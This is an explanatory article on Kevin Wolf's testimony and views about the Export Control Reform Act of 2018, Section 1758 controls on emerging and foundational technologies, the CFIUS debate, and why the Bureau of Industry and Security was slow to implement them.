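# Kevin Wolf on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and controls on emerging and foundational technologies

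## Who Kevin Wolf is and how the 2018 Act came about

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the permanent US statute for controlling exports of commercial goods, less sensitive military goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers these controls, which include the US restrictions on chips for artificial intelligence. BIS extended the chip restrictions in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on overseas data centres that rent out computing power.

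Section 1758 of the Act orders the government to find and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that the existing control lists miss. Kevin Wolf, a Washington lawyer who ran the dual-use control system from 2010 to 2017, argued for doing this through export control law while Congress was still deciding which area of law to use. He has since testified repeatedly on export controls.

### Official, lawyer and witness

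Wolf has worked on export controls since 1993, according to *Kevin Wolf*, a profile by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He served as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration until the last day of the Obama administration, 20 January 2017. Three days later the law firm Akin Gump (2017) announced that he had joined its international trade practice as a partner.

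His main project in office was Export Control Reform, the Obama administration's rewriting of the lists of controlled military items. In *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018), his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Wolf described a seven-year effort in which hundreds of experts went through tens of thousands of items and separated those that give the United States a significant military advantage from the less sensitive ones. One aim was to free officials to look at riskier buyers instead of reviewing licence applications for minor parts in allied supply chains, which the government never refused.

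The reform did much less for commercial technology. Wolf told the committee that his team put extra effort into the military lists and "only traditional efforts" into new commercial technologies of possible concern. He and his colleagues had also wanted a top-to-bottom review of the dual-use controls, but military priorities and a shortage of resources prevented it. When Congress took up unlisted commercial technology in 2017 and 2018, Wolf's office had left that work largely undone.

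Wolf is still a partner at the firm, now called Akin. His fellowship at CSET has ended, and CSET's profile now describes it in the past tense. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed the fellowship as current in *Kevin Wolf Bio* (2024), so he held both posts when he testified in 2023 and 2024.

Each time Wolf testified before Congress in 2017 and 2018, he said that his views were his own and that he was not advocating on anyone's behalf. He also practises export control law for industry. His firm biography, Akin's *Kevin J. Wolf, Partner, International Trade*, lists advising US semiconductor companies on complying with the regulations as part of his work. The narrow, clearly worded controls he consistently recommends suit exporters, and detailed controls create work for the lawyers who advise them. But he pursued the same kind of control in government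 before he joined Akin, and he regularly asks Congress for more enforcement money, which few companies would make their top priority. Readers can reasonably treat him as a very well-informed witness with a professional stake in the subject.

### What an export control is

Wolf has a stock definition of export controls, which he describes as "my entire professional life in one sentence." It has five parts:

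- **Movements.** The rules cover exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country.
- **People.** They bind both US and foreign persons, so a foreign company that resells an American machine may need a US licence.
- **Things.** They apply to physical goods, software, technology and some services. "Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using an item.
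- **Recipients.** They can turn on the destination, the end user or the end use.
- **Purposes.** They serve national security and foreign policy objectives.

Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which practitioners call a "deemed export".

BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, a description of items that may need a licence. Wolf gives examples of why a civilian product might be on the list. A machine tool that makes airliner parts could also make the skin of a missile, and a circuit that a mobile phone network needs might be critical to a military radar. Separate State Department regulations cover the most sensitive military items.

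Besides listing items, BIS can require a licence for an ordinary, unlisted item because of its intended use, for instance in a weapons of mass destruction programme. It can also restrict exports to particular recipients. If it puts a foreign company on its Entity List, American suppliers may lose the right to send that company anything, even coffee cups, as Wolf told the House committee. BIS can notify a single exporter that one particular kind of shipment now needs a licence. Wolf calls this variety both the virtue and the vice of the EAR. Controls can fit the threat closely, but the government must first identify the threat, and the result is complicated.

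Most of the EAR implements commitments that the United States has made in four multilateral regimes, voluntary groups of roughly 30 to 40 countries that agree by consensus on what to control. Agreement can take a long time, but Wolf prefers this route. In *Examining the Operations of the Committee on Foreign Investment* (2017), he told a House subcommittee that when one country acts alone, foreign companies have a reason to develop the technology elsewhere, and in the long run the control hurts domestic industry without denying the technology to its target. He made an exception for short-term controls. In 2012 he and his colleagues had created a procedure, the "0Y521" series, that lets BIS control an unlisted technology immediately and unilaterally while the government seeks agreement from the regimes.

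Wolf also rejects the common idea that export controls should "balance" security against economic interests. In his view, security is paramount and the task is to calibrate controls to avoid needless damage. On the same principle, he opposes using controls as industrial policy. At the March 2018 hearing, Representative Brad Sherman asked whether Commerce would ever block an export to keep an industry and its jobs in America. Wolf replied that jobs were not a factor in licensing decisions.

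### Rules without a statute

When Wolf gave that answer, no permanent statute authorized the regulations. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress had written with the Soviet bloc in mind, expired in 2001. Presidents then kept the EAR in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president wide economic powers during national emergencies. They relied on an executive order and yearly notices that continued the emergency.

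Members of both parties found this embarrassing. At the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018), the senior Democrat, Eliot Engel, pointed out that the government had processed some 34,000 licences the year before under "temporary authority" nearly two decades old. Sherman said this was not how the rule of law was supposed to work, though he conceded that the arrangement had worked, "more or less."

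Wolf took a milder position, telling Engel that the emergency powers gave the existing regulations sufficient legal authority despite the lapse. He still thought a permanent statute would be better, partly because it would express the will of Congress about a world that had changed a great deal since 1979. Sherman mentioned many earlier attempts to update the law, but the 2018 attempt came with a more pressing worry.

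### The argument over deals with China

That worry was about Chinese investment. Under its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, the Chinese government aimed to dominate strategic technologies, partly by acquiring them from American and allied companies. Many in Washington feared that joint ventures and minority stakes would give Chinese firms early-stage technology that was too new to be on any control list, and these firms' civilian and military work was hard to tell apart.

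The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, could review a deal only if it might give a foreign person control of a US business. On 8 November 2017 Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) to widen CFIUS's powers, as Senator Mike Crapo recalled in *Crapo Statement at Hearing on CFIUS Reform* (2018).

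The first version of FIRRMA would also have let CFIUS review some outbound deals. It covered any arrangement, such as a joint venture abroad, through which a "United States critical technology company" contributed intellectual property and associated support to a foreign person. Ordinary customer relationships were exempt. Wolf criticized this provision in detail before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in April 2018, in *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process* (2018).

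He thought it caught far too much. Jurisdiction depended on the kind of company involved, and the deal itself did not have to convey any critical technology. If a firm dealt in such technology anywhere in its business, even its harmless foreign ventures would fall within CFIUS's reach. The definition of "critical technology" extended that reach further. It covered everything on any export control list, including widely available products, as well as "emerging" technologies that were on no list and had no process for being listed. Nearly every technology company shares intellectual property and support with foreign partners in the normal course of business. Wolf expected companies to file benign deals just to be safe, foreign partners to look for non-American firms, and CFIUS staff to lose time they needed for the dangerous cases.

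The provision also covered too little because it exempted ordinary customers. An American company could have sold a Chinese buyer the same know-how that CFIUS might have blocked in a joint venture. Wolf argued that if a technology is sensitive enough for the government to stop a venture over it, the government should control its release to foreign persons of concern "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction."

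The usual shorthand for these two objections is that the bill would produce both "over-controls and under-controls". The phrase appears in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a September client alert from Akin Gump that names Wolf as its first contact. The alert presents the point as a consensus that emerged from the hearings, but this is the winning side's account, and the other approach had serious support. Heath Tarbert, the Treasury official responsible for CFIUS policy, backed the original bill before the Senate Banking Committee in *Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert*. Alan Estevez, a former senior Pentagon official who later ran BIS, wanted CFIUS to have more power over joint ventures, according to *House Subcommittee Examines CFIUS, New Bipartisan Legislation Would Expand Authority*, a summary of the House hearing at which he and Wolf both spoke.

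Wolf set out their case fairly in his April testimony. They argued that technology changes faster than regulations do and that, with novel technologies, the government "does not know what it does not know." They therefore wanted CFIUS to be able to review most investment deals, stop the few that mattered and let the rest proceed. Wolf's camp wanted officials to first identify the specific technologies of concern, then control them for the countries and users that posed a threat.

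His comparison of sales with joint ventures is a good argument that a control tied to deals will miss some technology transfers. It does not answer the other camp's main doubt, which was whether officials could identify the right technologies in time. BIS had studied additive manufacturing (3D printing) and driverless vehicles during Wolf's tenure, and he told the House committee in March that it had been particularly difficult to say which parts of either field warranted control. Mario Mancuso, who had run BIS under George W. Bush, agreed with Wolf at the same hearing that the legal authority was broad enough. He was less sure about the resources and the practice, especially for technology transferred within the United States.

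### How the task moved into export control law

In September 2017, before FIRRMA existed, Wolf told the Senate Banking Committee in *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2017) that CFIUS can control a technology transfer only if there is a "covered transaction", a deal within its jurisdiction, while export controls don't require one. He said that if concerns arise about a technology, the government should control that technology for the destinations of concern.

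This changed what the legislation needed to do. Most of the concern about outbound deals was about technology leaving the country, and BIS could already control a technology at any stage of its development, under any form of contract. The 2012 procedure allowed it to do so overnight. Wolf admitted that the system lacked a regular, separate effort to look for emerging commercial technologies. Congress could require one without building a second technology transfer regime inside CFIUS.

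Engel and the committee's Republican chairman, Ed Royce, had introduced an export control bill a few weeks before the March hearing, and section 109 already contained such a requirement. Wolf told them that the answer to the hearing's question was in that section. In his summary, the agencies would run a well-funded search that drew on experts from outside the usual system, publish proposed controls for comment except in an emergency, tailor the final rules to the countries and users of concern, and then work to persuade allies to join them.

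He was even warmer about section 102, the bill's statement of policy. He wrote that in his "personal view" it "is perfect" for this part of the export control system, although a footnote flagged what looked like drafting errors elsewhere, including in the definition of a "U.S. person". He was describing the bill as introduced, five months before it became law. Akin Gump's alert describes the policy statement in the final Act as a fairly accurate record of how BIS had come to work since 1979. Under that statement, the government should use controls only after considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as security and foreign policy require. Wolf's praise is less surprising given that Congress was largely writing down an approach he had administered for seven years.

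ECRA and FIRRMA became law on 13 August 2018 as parts of the annual defence authorisation act. CFIUS did not get the power over outbound ventures, and the job of identifying the technologies went to an interagency process led by BIS. However, Akin Gump's lawyers noticed a parenthesis in Section 1758 that lets BIS impose interim controls on particular exporters. They judged that it gave BIS much the same case-by-case power to stop a transfer that FIRRMA's sponsors had wanted for CFIUS.

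After the Act passed, Wolf told Microwave Journal that it was "not perfect" but "remarkable". He acknowledged that people would worry about poor implementation or too few staff, and urged companies to hold the executive branch to the standards Congress set.

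## What the Act requires before a technology is controlled

Those standards are mostly in Section 1758 of the Act, which Wolf usually cites as section 4817, its number in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The section sets up a process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies, requires the Commerce Department to control them, and requires the State Department to ask other countries to do the same.

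### Finding the technologies

The president must establish a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that includes Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies as appropriate. During the 2018 debate, some people wanted a single agency, such as the Defense Department, to choose which technologies to control. Akin Gump's lawyers thought Congress chose an interagency process so that every agency with relevant expertise would have a say. They took "ongoing" to mean that identifying technologies once would not be enough.

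The agencies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, what CFIUS learns from reviewing deals, and advice from BIS's committees of outside experts. One committee has to look five to ten years ahead, and at least half its members should hold security clearances so that officials can show them classified material. In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021) said that Congress recognised that these technologies are hard to understand and that even good government staff would not always know them, so BIS must find any expertise it lacks.

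To be identified under the Act, a technology must be "essential to the national security of the United States". It must also fall outside five existing categories of "critical technologies", which cover most items on the export control lists. Low-end goods on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons remain eligible. Exporters can generally send these to China without a licence, and in August 2020 BIS said that some of them might warrant review as foundational technologies.

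Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational". BIS has used "emerging" for technologies that are not yet mature and "foundational" for mature ones, according to Wolf's (2019) conference slides, *Developments in U.S. Export Control Law, Regulations, and Policy*. Congress also left "national security" undefined, which Wolf later treated as the central problem. The Act still narrows the field by requiring that a technology be "essential" to national security. Akin Gump's lawyers pointed out that export control statutes since 1949 had allowed controls for national security, foreign policy or short supply. Section 1758 mentions only national security and sets a higher standard for it, so a control that merely protected an American industry from competition should not qualify.

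### What the agencies have to weigh

During the search, the agencies must "take into account" how the technology is developing in foreign countries, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

All three reflect the risk of acting alone that Wolf had described to Congress in 2017. If a Chinese buyer could buy from a Dutch supplier instead, for example, an American control would give that supplier the sale and the income to develop the next version.

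Companies usually know more about foreign competitors than officials do. Akin Gump's 2018 alert advised them that simply telling BIS a technology is widely available would not help, because officials need the name of a foreign company that supplies it and, ideally, the company's brochure.

The process must also "include a notice and comment period". Wolf told the commission in 2021 that BIS therefore has to publish any unilateral control under Section 1758 as a proposed rule first. He called this a "double check" and, having worked on hundreds of regulations, urged drafters to be humble about how easily they make mistakes. The advice is sensible, but his reading of the requirement goes a bit further than the text. The comment period is part of the process for identifying technologies, and the section doesn't mention proposed rules. BIS could plausibly comply by asking the public about a technology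 before drafting any control. The section also allows the interim controls on particular exporters that Akin Gump's lawyers had noticed in 2018.

### From a finding to a licence

Once the agencies identify a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. The only fixed minimum is that BIS must require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia and Iran. For other countries, BIS can choose the controls, but it must consider existing restrictions on the country and the technology's likely uses and users. A licence requirement for China also covers deemed exports to Chinese nationals in the United States, although Wolf noted that BIS could make exceptions.

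BIS may write exceptions into its rules even to the minimum requirement, and it does not have to require a licence for certain ordinary transactions, such as selling a finished product with its usual technical information to a regular customer. Wolf had criticised the original investment bill for exempting ordinary customers, whereas Section 1758 lets BIS require a licence for those sales. When a joint venture applies for a licence, BIS can also make it name the significant foreign owners of its foreign partners.

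The State Department must then propose adding the technology to the relevant multilateral regime's control list. If the regime has not added it after three years, the responsible agency head "may determine" whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control. The statute does not require that decision or end the control if nobody makes it, although Akin Gump's lawyers wrote that Commerce "must decide" at that point.

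Some technologies will have little chance of being added to a regime's control list. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, a controlled item should be a major or key element of military capabilities, and governments should be able to specify it clearly and control it effectively. Russia is a member, so it can block any addition. Akin Gump's lawyers concluded that the administration should propose only controls that meet a regime's standard. A commercial technology with no clear military link could fail that standard even if the U.S. government considers it "essential to the national security."

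Identifying a technology also affects investors, because the technology becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS purposes. Pilot rules that the Treasury put into effect in November 2018 required investors from any country to notify CFIUS 45 days before taking even certain non-controlling stakes in American businesses that dealt in critical technologies. Wolf told the commission that Congress wanted these extra filings as well as the export controls. A start-up that has never exported anything may therefore need to work out the export status of its technology before it accepts foreign money. Commerce must report to CFIUS and Congress at least every 180 days on what it has done under the section.

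### The general policy

Besides Section 1758, the Act contains a general statement of policy, section 4811 of the U.S. Code. Paragraph (1) requires "full consideration" of the economic impact and allows restrictions only as far as necessary, for instance on items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Paragraph (2)(G) calls for controls to focus on "core technologies" and other items that could pose a serious national security threat.

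Paragraphs (5) and (6) favor acting with allies. The first describes multilateral controls as the most effective. The second describes unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" as generally less effective, and limits their use to protecting specific US interests.

None of this forbids a unilateral control, but two other paragraphs strengthen the case for caution. Paragraph (3) treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as a national security need in itself. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership and avoid damaging it. Paragraph (11) allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it.

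Taken literally, paragraph (11) would be very hard to satisfy, because a control that preserves American military superiority may well cause an American company to lose its lead in a foreign market. Akin Gump's lawyers conceded that some of the provisions may seem contradictory, and treated them as examples of the choices officials make daily. Paragraph (10), by contrast, calls for a "regular and robust process" to identify emerging technologies and regulate their release regardless of the transaction, which is what Wolf had argued for in 2018.

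### The procedure Wolf created in 2012

Wolf told the commission that the three-year step follows the "0Y521" procedure he had created at BIS. His firm's 2018 alert went further, describing Section 1758 as essentially a codification of that procedure. 0Y521 is a classification code. Zero is the miscellaneous category of the Commerce Control List, Y stands for a letter that gives the type of item (D for software, for example), 5 marks a control that only the United States imposes, and 21 matches the equivalent category on the State Department's munitions list.

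The procedure took effect with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). Commerce can control an unlisted item if Defense and State agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. The bureau called this a "fairly high threshold" and did not expect many items to meet it.

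| | 0Y521 (2012) | Section 1758 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to search | None | Continuing |
| Test | Significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons | Essential to national security |
| Public comment | BIS may invite it | The identification process must include it |
| Licence requirement | Every country except Canada | At least countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo |
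| Duration | One year, with two one-year extensions if the government has made a proposal to a regime; longer only if the head of BIS finds it necessary | No expiry date; an official may review the control if a regime has not adopted it after three years |

The government already had the legal power to control such technologies, but the 2018 Act required it to search for them and report to Congress on that work twice a year. Previously, officials had generally come across 0Y521 candidates when a company asked how to classify a product, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020).

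Congress required a comment period and consideration of foreign availability only for controls imposed under the new duty, and it left the old procedure, 0Y521, in place. Officials who wanted to control something quickly therefore had good reason to keep using 0Y521.

### Five showings, or two conditions and three considerations

In June 2019 Wolf told the Senate Banking Committee that the Act "essentially" demands five showings from BIS. Wolf's slides from that October set out the elements of the standard for a unilateral control. Put as things BIS would have to show, they are:

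1. The technology is essential to US national security.
2. The multilateral regimes do not already cover it.
3. Foreign developers do not already have it.
4. A control would not harm its development in the United States.
5. A control would keep it from countries of concern.

Few technologies would pass all five standards. Wolf forecast that if the Trump administration applied them strictly, it would control only "a very small list" of immature technologies unique to the United States. He thought the controls could reach any of the fields in "Made in China 2025" if the administration defined national security as broadly as it had in its trade policy. He guessed that the list would be short, and he expected that the government would eventually have controlled the technologies on it anyway.

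That guess was about emerging technologies. For foundational technologies, Wolf predicted China-specific controls on many items that BIS had decontrolled or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. That list would be much longer and is hard to reconcile with the five showings, because foundational technologies are by definition basic and common.

Both outcomes could be lawful because of how the statute is worded. A technology must meet the first two elements to fall under Section 1758. The agencies must "take into account" the other three, but they can still decide that other things matter more. For example, they might accept some harm to American research in return for a short delay in a rival's military programme.

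Wolf's firm had read the text this way in 2018. Its lawyers wrote that the clause on foreign development "does not prohibit" controls on technologies under development abroad, and described the clause on domestic harm as a "high bar". Wolf took a similar position in his 2021 testimony when he said that a widely available technology is "not a good candidate" for a unilateral control. But he later testified that the section's standards were "to not impose unilateral controls on widely available technologies", a rule that the statute does not contain.

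Wolf's reading works better as a description of how a careful agency would behave than as a statement of what the law requires. Paragraphs (1), (3) and (6) of the policy statement support restraint, and officials who controlled a technology that China could easily buy elsewhere would be expected to explain why. But they would not have to prove all five points first, and an administration that wanted a longer list of controlled technologies could draw one up within the Act.

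### Taking apart a missile and taking apart AI

Wolf's favourite comparison to show why this work is difficult starts with a missile. Experts can take one apart and list the components, software and technology needed to develop, produce and use it. The reason for control is obvious, so the list makes sense even if other countries also make missiles. Parts already on the regimes' lists do not enter the Section 1758 process.

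Wolf said it is "massively harder" to "take apart" artificial intelligence. Much of it is know-how that people around the world develop with widely available tools and send across borders every day. Officials need to know what they are trying to prevent before they can tell which pieces matter.

BIS attempted one such piece in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The rule covered software for training a type of neural network to recognise objects in geospatial images, such as satellite photographs, and in sets of measured points called point clouds. To come under control, the software had to do all of the following:

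- let a user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house
- even out differences in their scale, colour and rotation
- train the network to detect the object
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

Akin Gump's lawyers called this the first dual-use control explicitly on a kind of AI software. BIS imposed it through 0Y521 rather than Section 1758, so applying Section 1758 to it here is only an illustration. Much of the detail comes from the lawyers' questions about the actual rule.

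The agencies would first need to state the purpose of the control. BIS had found that the software might provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, but it did not describe the threat. If the aim were to stop a rival's forces from spotting military vehicles in satellite pictures faster than human analysts could, the agencies would then have to decide whether preventing this was "essential".

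The next step would be to look for comparable foreign products, but the definitions make this difficult. The lawyers asked whether matching "rotational patterns" was just a common feature of image-recognition programs. They also asked whether "geospatial" imagery might include data from a car's laser sensors, or even a panoramic phone video. The more broadly these terms are read, the more foreign products would be comparable and the less a US control would achieve. The control might also cover some open-source programs.

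The 0Y521 control could also be awkward for American research. Employers needed a licence to release the source code to a foreign engineer on a work visa in the United States, even if that engineer had written it. Canadians were exempt. A Section 1758 control could have been narrower, because the statutory minimum covers only embargoed countries. A law-firm note on JD Supra warned that, because of the 0Y521 control, foreign buyers of companies involved in the software might also need a CFIUS review.

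Section 1758 would have required a comment period during identification. BIS made its rule effective on the day of publication, 6 January 2020, and then took comments for two months. Akin Gump's lawyers did not know why BIS had chosen 0Y521, but suspected that the agencies wanted an immediate control and that Section 1758 would have made them publish a proposal first.

BIS planned to propose the control to Wassenaar and extended it twice, the second time in 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The current table of 0Y521 items, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software loses its listing unless BIS reissues or reclassifies it. BIS has not amended the table since January 2022, so the control appears to have lapsed after three years. A control under Section 1758 would have stayed in force until BIS removed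 it.

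## Why the emerging and foundational technology controls came slowly

In the Act's first three years, the United States imposed only one control by itself as a result of the new search. That control covered imagery software, and BIS used the older 0Y521 procedure for it. All the other technologies BIS counted as results of the search went through the multilateral regimes.

BIS began in November 2018, three months after the Act passed, by asking the public how to identify emerging technologies. Its notice named 14 broad fields and gave 45 examples. Eleven of these were in AI, including neural networks, computer vision and AI chips. The notice drew 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff paper for the US-China Commission.

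| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | Asked for comment on emerging technologies |
| May 2019 | Controlled five technologies agreed in a regime, including post-quantum cryptography |
| January 2020 | Controlled the imagery software unilaterally |
| June 2020 | Controlled 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and toxins |
| August 2020 | Asked for comment on foundational technologies |
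| October 2020 | Controlled a further group of technologies agreed in a regime |
| November 2020 | Proposed a control on software for DNA synthesis machines, and made it final in October 2021 |
| May 2022 | Proposed controls on four marine toxins and stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" |
| August 2022 | Controlled four technologies agreed in a regime, including software for designing the most advanced chips |

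*Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021), testimony from the bureau's acting head, reports that BIS had counted 37 emerging technologies by September 2021, 36 of them controlled through the regimes. Wolf credited the Trump administration with "more than 35". The total is less impressive than it sounds. If BIS counted each item separately, the June 2020 rule alone supplied about two-thirds of it, and Rafaelof could see no direct link between that rule and the 14 fields.

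Under Section 1758, the United States is also supposed to control a technology first and then propose the control to the regimes. BIS mostly waited for a regime to agree. Even for the DNA software, it published a proposal but finished its rule only after the regime had adopted the control. In his 2021 testimony, Wolf emphasised a sentence in the Act saying that the new work should be "in addition to" the usual updating of regime lists. On that reading, 36 regime controls are weak evidence that BIS was doing the new work Congress had asked for.

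In 2022, BIS began calling both emerging and foundational technologies "Section 1758 technologies". The change made no legal difference because Congress had set the same test and the same consequences for both.

### What the critics said

Members of Congress were unhappy within a year. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in July 2019, published as *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), Senator Jon Tester objected that the administration had sent nobody to answer questions. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, was more worried that the administration was mixing security decisions with trade, as he thought it had done with the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. By November some members were calling Commerce slow, according to Akin Gump's *Inside U.S. Trade Quotes Kevin Wolf on Commerce Department's First Emerging Tech* (2019).

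Rafaelof's paper of June 2021 was much harsher. She wrote that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities", and suggested that Congress consider an inspector general's investigation and ask whether Commerce should keep the job. The views in the paper were hers and not necessarily the commission's. Reuters reported that Commerce declined to respond to it directly. That November the commission itself recommended that Congress give the task of identifying the most sensitive technologies to a new White House group chaired by the Secretary of Defense, according to Cotoia, a compliance consultant.

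David Hanke (2021), who had helped draft FIRRMA as an aide to Senator Cornyn and testified on the same panel as Wolf in September 2021, gave the most detailed criticism. He called the process "incredibly slow" and said that BIS had yet to impose any foundational technology controls. He also blamed Congress's design of the process. The Senate's version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS decide which technologies were essential to national security. House negotiators gave that decision to Commerce, so CFIUS could review a small foreign stake in a technology start-up only if the start-up's technology was already controlled.

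Hanke gave the example of a Chinese state-owned company that takes a 10 per cent voting stake and a board seat in an American quantum computing firm. If BIS has not controlled that firm's technology, CFIUS cannot review the deal. The Wassenaar Arrangement can take two to three years to agree on a control, while venture capital deals often happen quickly.

Some trade lawyers thought the damage was smaller. They told Export Compliance Daily (2021), a trade publication, that CFIUS was still catching unreported deals, especially in semiconductors. But CFIUS must already have had the power to review those deals. Hanke was describing deals outside its jurisdiction, which CFIUS couldn't review even if it found them.

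Hanke had helped write the bill whose approach lost in 2018, so he had a motive to think the winning approach was failing. Even so, his example follows from the law Congress passed.

### BIS's defence

Pelter told the commission there were "misunderstandings" about what BIS had done. The agencies that pay for advanced research were often outside the export control system, and BIS had to bring them in. BIS and the National Security Council had set up interagency working groups for particular technologies. It was also hard to write a clear rule for a technology that still existed mainly in theory.

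His main argument was about foreign supply. In many of these fields the United States was one of several leaders, and China was close behind, so he saw the same risk in acting alone that Wolf did.

Pelter's evidence came from satellites, which the United States began treating as military items in 1999 while other countries kept them under looser dual-use rules. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. In a later BIS survey, companies estimated that they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales opportunities from 2009 to 2012. The market share figures don't show how much of the fall the rules caused. The survey is more direct evidence of their effect, although companies that dislike a rule may overestimate what it costs them.

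Pelter also blamed the pandemic, saying that officials could no longer settle differences in hallway conversations (Export Compliance Daily, 2021). The pandemic can explain some of the delay after March 2020, but the Act was already a year and a half old by then. In Law360's *Commerce Official Defends Slow Pace Of Tech Control Rules*, the Commerce Department's top export control official denied that the department was deliberately delaying the controls.

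On foundational technologies, Pelter pointed to a 2020 rule that required licences for more kinds of goods if the exporter knew they were going to the Chinese military. He said this met the objective of the foundational requirement, but it met only part of that objective. According to Hanke, Congress had wanted these controls because American companies were passing older semiconductor know-how to Chinese partners in joint ventures. A rule about known military customers would miss a venture that made chips for civilian buyers.

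### Wolf's missing definition

Wolf replied to critics that nobody could yet tell whether BIS was moving "too slow, too fast, or just right". The export control regimes cover items that help to make weapons, which officials can trace, in his usual comparison, by taking apart a missile. But no administration had said what "national security" meant beyond those items.

Wolf listed seven problems that people in Washington wanted export controls to address, including competition with China, supply chain security, theft of intellectual property and human rights abuses. Officials would consider different items for each problem. To stop mass surveillance, for example, BIS might look at facial recognition software, which would be irrelevant to protecting supply chains.

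Wolf therefore wanted a senior official to announce a definition that both parties could accept. His model was a speech that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, gave early in the Obama administration. For seven years, Wolf and his colleagues went back to it whenever they were unsure what Export Control Reform was for. He admitted that a clear announcement could lead companies to move their research abroad before the controls arrived. He called this the "export control Heisenberg Effect" and asked Congress to forgive officials who were sometimes vague in public.

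The argument explains why BIS would have trouble deciding what to control, but it explains much less about why the preparatory work took so long. BIS began recruiting members for its expert committee on emerging technologies in August 2018, but the committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020. BIS took two years to ask the public about foundational technologies, including how to define them.

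BIS also had a narrower definition it could have used in the meantime. In its August 2020 notice, which Wolf quoted at length, BIS said it might review items that helped a foreign country develop conventional weapons, build weapons of mass destruction or collect intelligence. Critics could fairly judge BIS by how quickly it identified such technologies.

Wolf himself said that defining national security is a normal job for the executive branch. If so, the critics could fairly count the missing definition as part of the executive branch's delay. Pelter did not mention the missing definition among his reasons.

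### Technology, foreign supply and money

Wolf's next explanation was that AI and quantum computing are hard to divide into items for control because they are largely shared know-how. Eric Hirschhorn, who headed BIS while Wolf worked there, had made a similar point to the Senate Banking Committee in 2019. He said officials struggle to write a precise rule about a new technology until people apply it in fairly specific ways. He added that it may already be too late to control foundational technologies, because foreign companies sell them too. He asked the senators to give the Act time to work.

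This is persuasive for AI research, but less so for AI chips, which were also on the November 2018 list. A chip is a physical product with measurable performance, and BIS eventually controlled AI chips by their performance, though it used other powers.

Foreign availability is also hard to establish. Officials depend on companies for this information, and Wolf pointed out that companies often don't know what their competitors are developing. But BIS had 246 responses to start from. The larger problem is that BIS gave up speed by relying on the multilateral regimes, even though Wolf also said Congress wanted the administration to "move quicker than the multilateral system permits". The multilateral route was also becoming harder. In a chronology he gave the commission three years later, Wolf dated the start of Wassenaar's breakdown to 2021, as Russia and other members blocked new controls.

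The explanation Wolf has pressed hardest is that BIS lacks money. In 2021 he told the commission that budget increases that did little more than cover the rising cost of living would not be enough for BIS. At a House hearing in May 2023 he asked for "at least a doubling" of its budget and perhaps a quadrupling, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*. His written testimony for that hearing has a section headed "Resources Resources Resources" (Wolf 2023, in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*).

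BIS had a strong case for more resources. It had handled 41,446 licence applications in the 2021 financial year, and since 2022 it had also run large new sets of controls on Russia and China. Wolf calculated that the 2024 budget for export control work was flat, excluding computing costs and a separate supply chain programme. He also said that BIS could not properly measure whether any of its controls worked.

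A lack of money is a weaker explanation for the first three years. In the same testimony, Wolf said that BIS's budget "grew materially" under the Trump administration, which was in office for most of that period. BIS also didn't ask for much help with this task. According to Rafaelof, its 2021 budget request included five more posts for identifying emerging and foundational technologies. Wolf told the commission that an administration short of resources has to ask Congress for them, and by that standard BIS was partly at fault.

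Two other witnesses at the 2023 hearing denied that money was the main problem. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said its licensing officials were too friendly to business and needed "a complete culture shift". Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon official, said BIS took a "business-first view" of applications. In his testimony, Wolf answered such criticism by pointing out that the Defense, State and Energy departments can all appeal against a licence. In 2021 they and Commerce sent 568 cases to the first level of appeal and 80 to the second.

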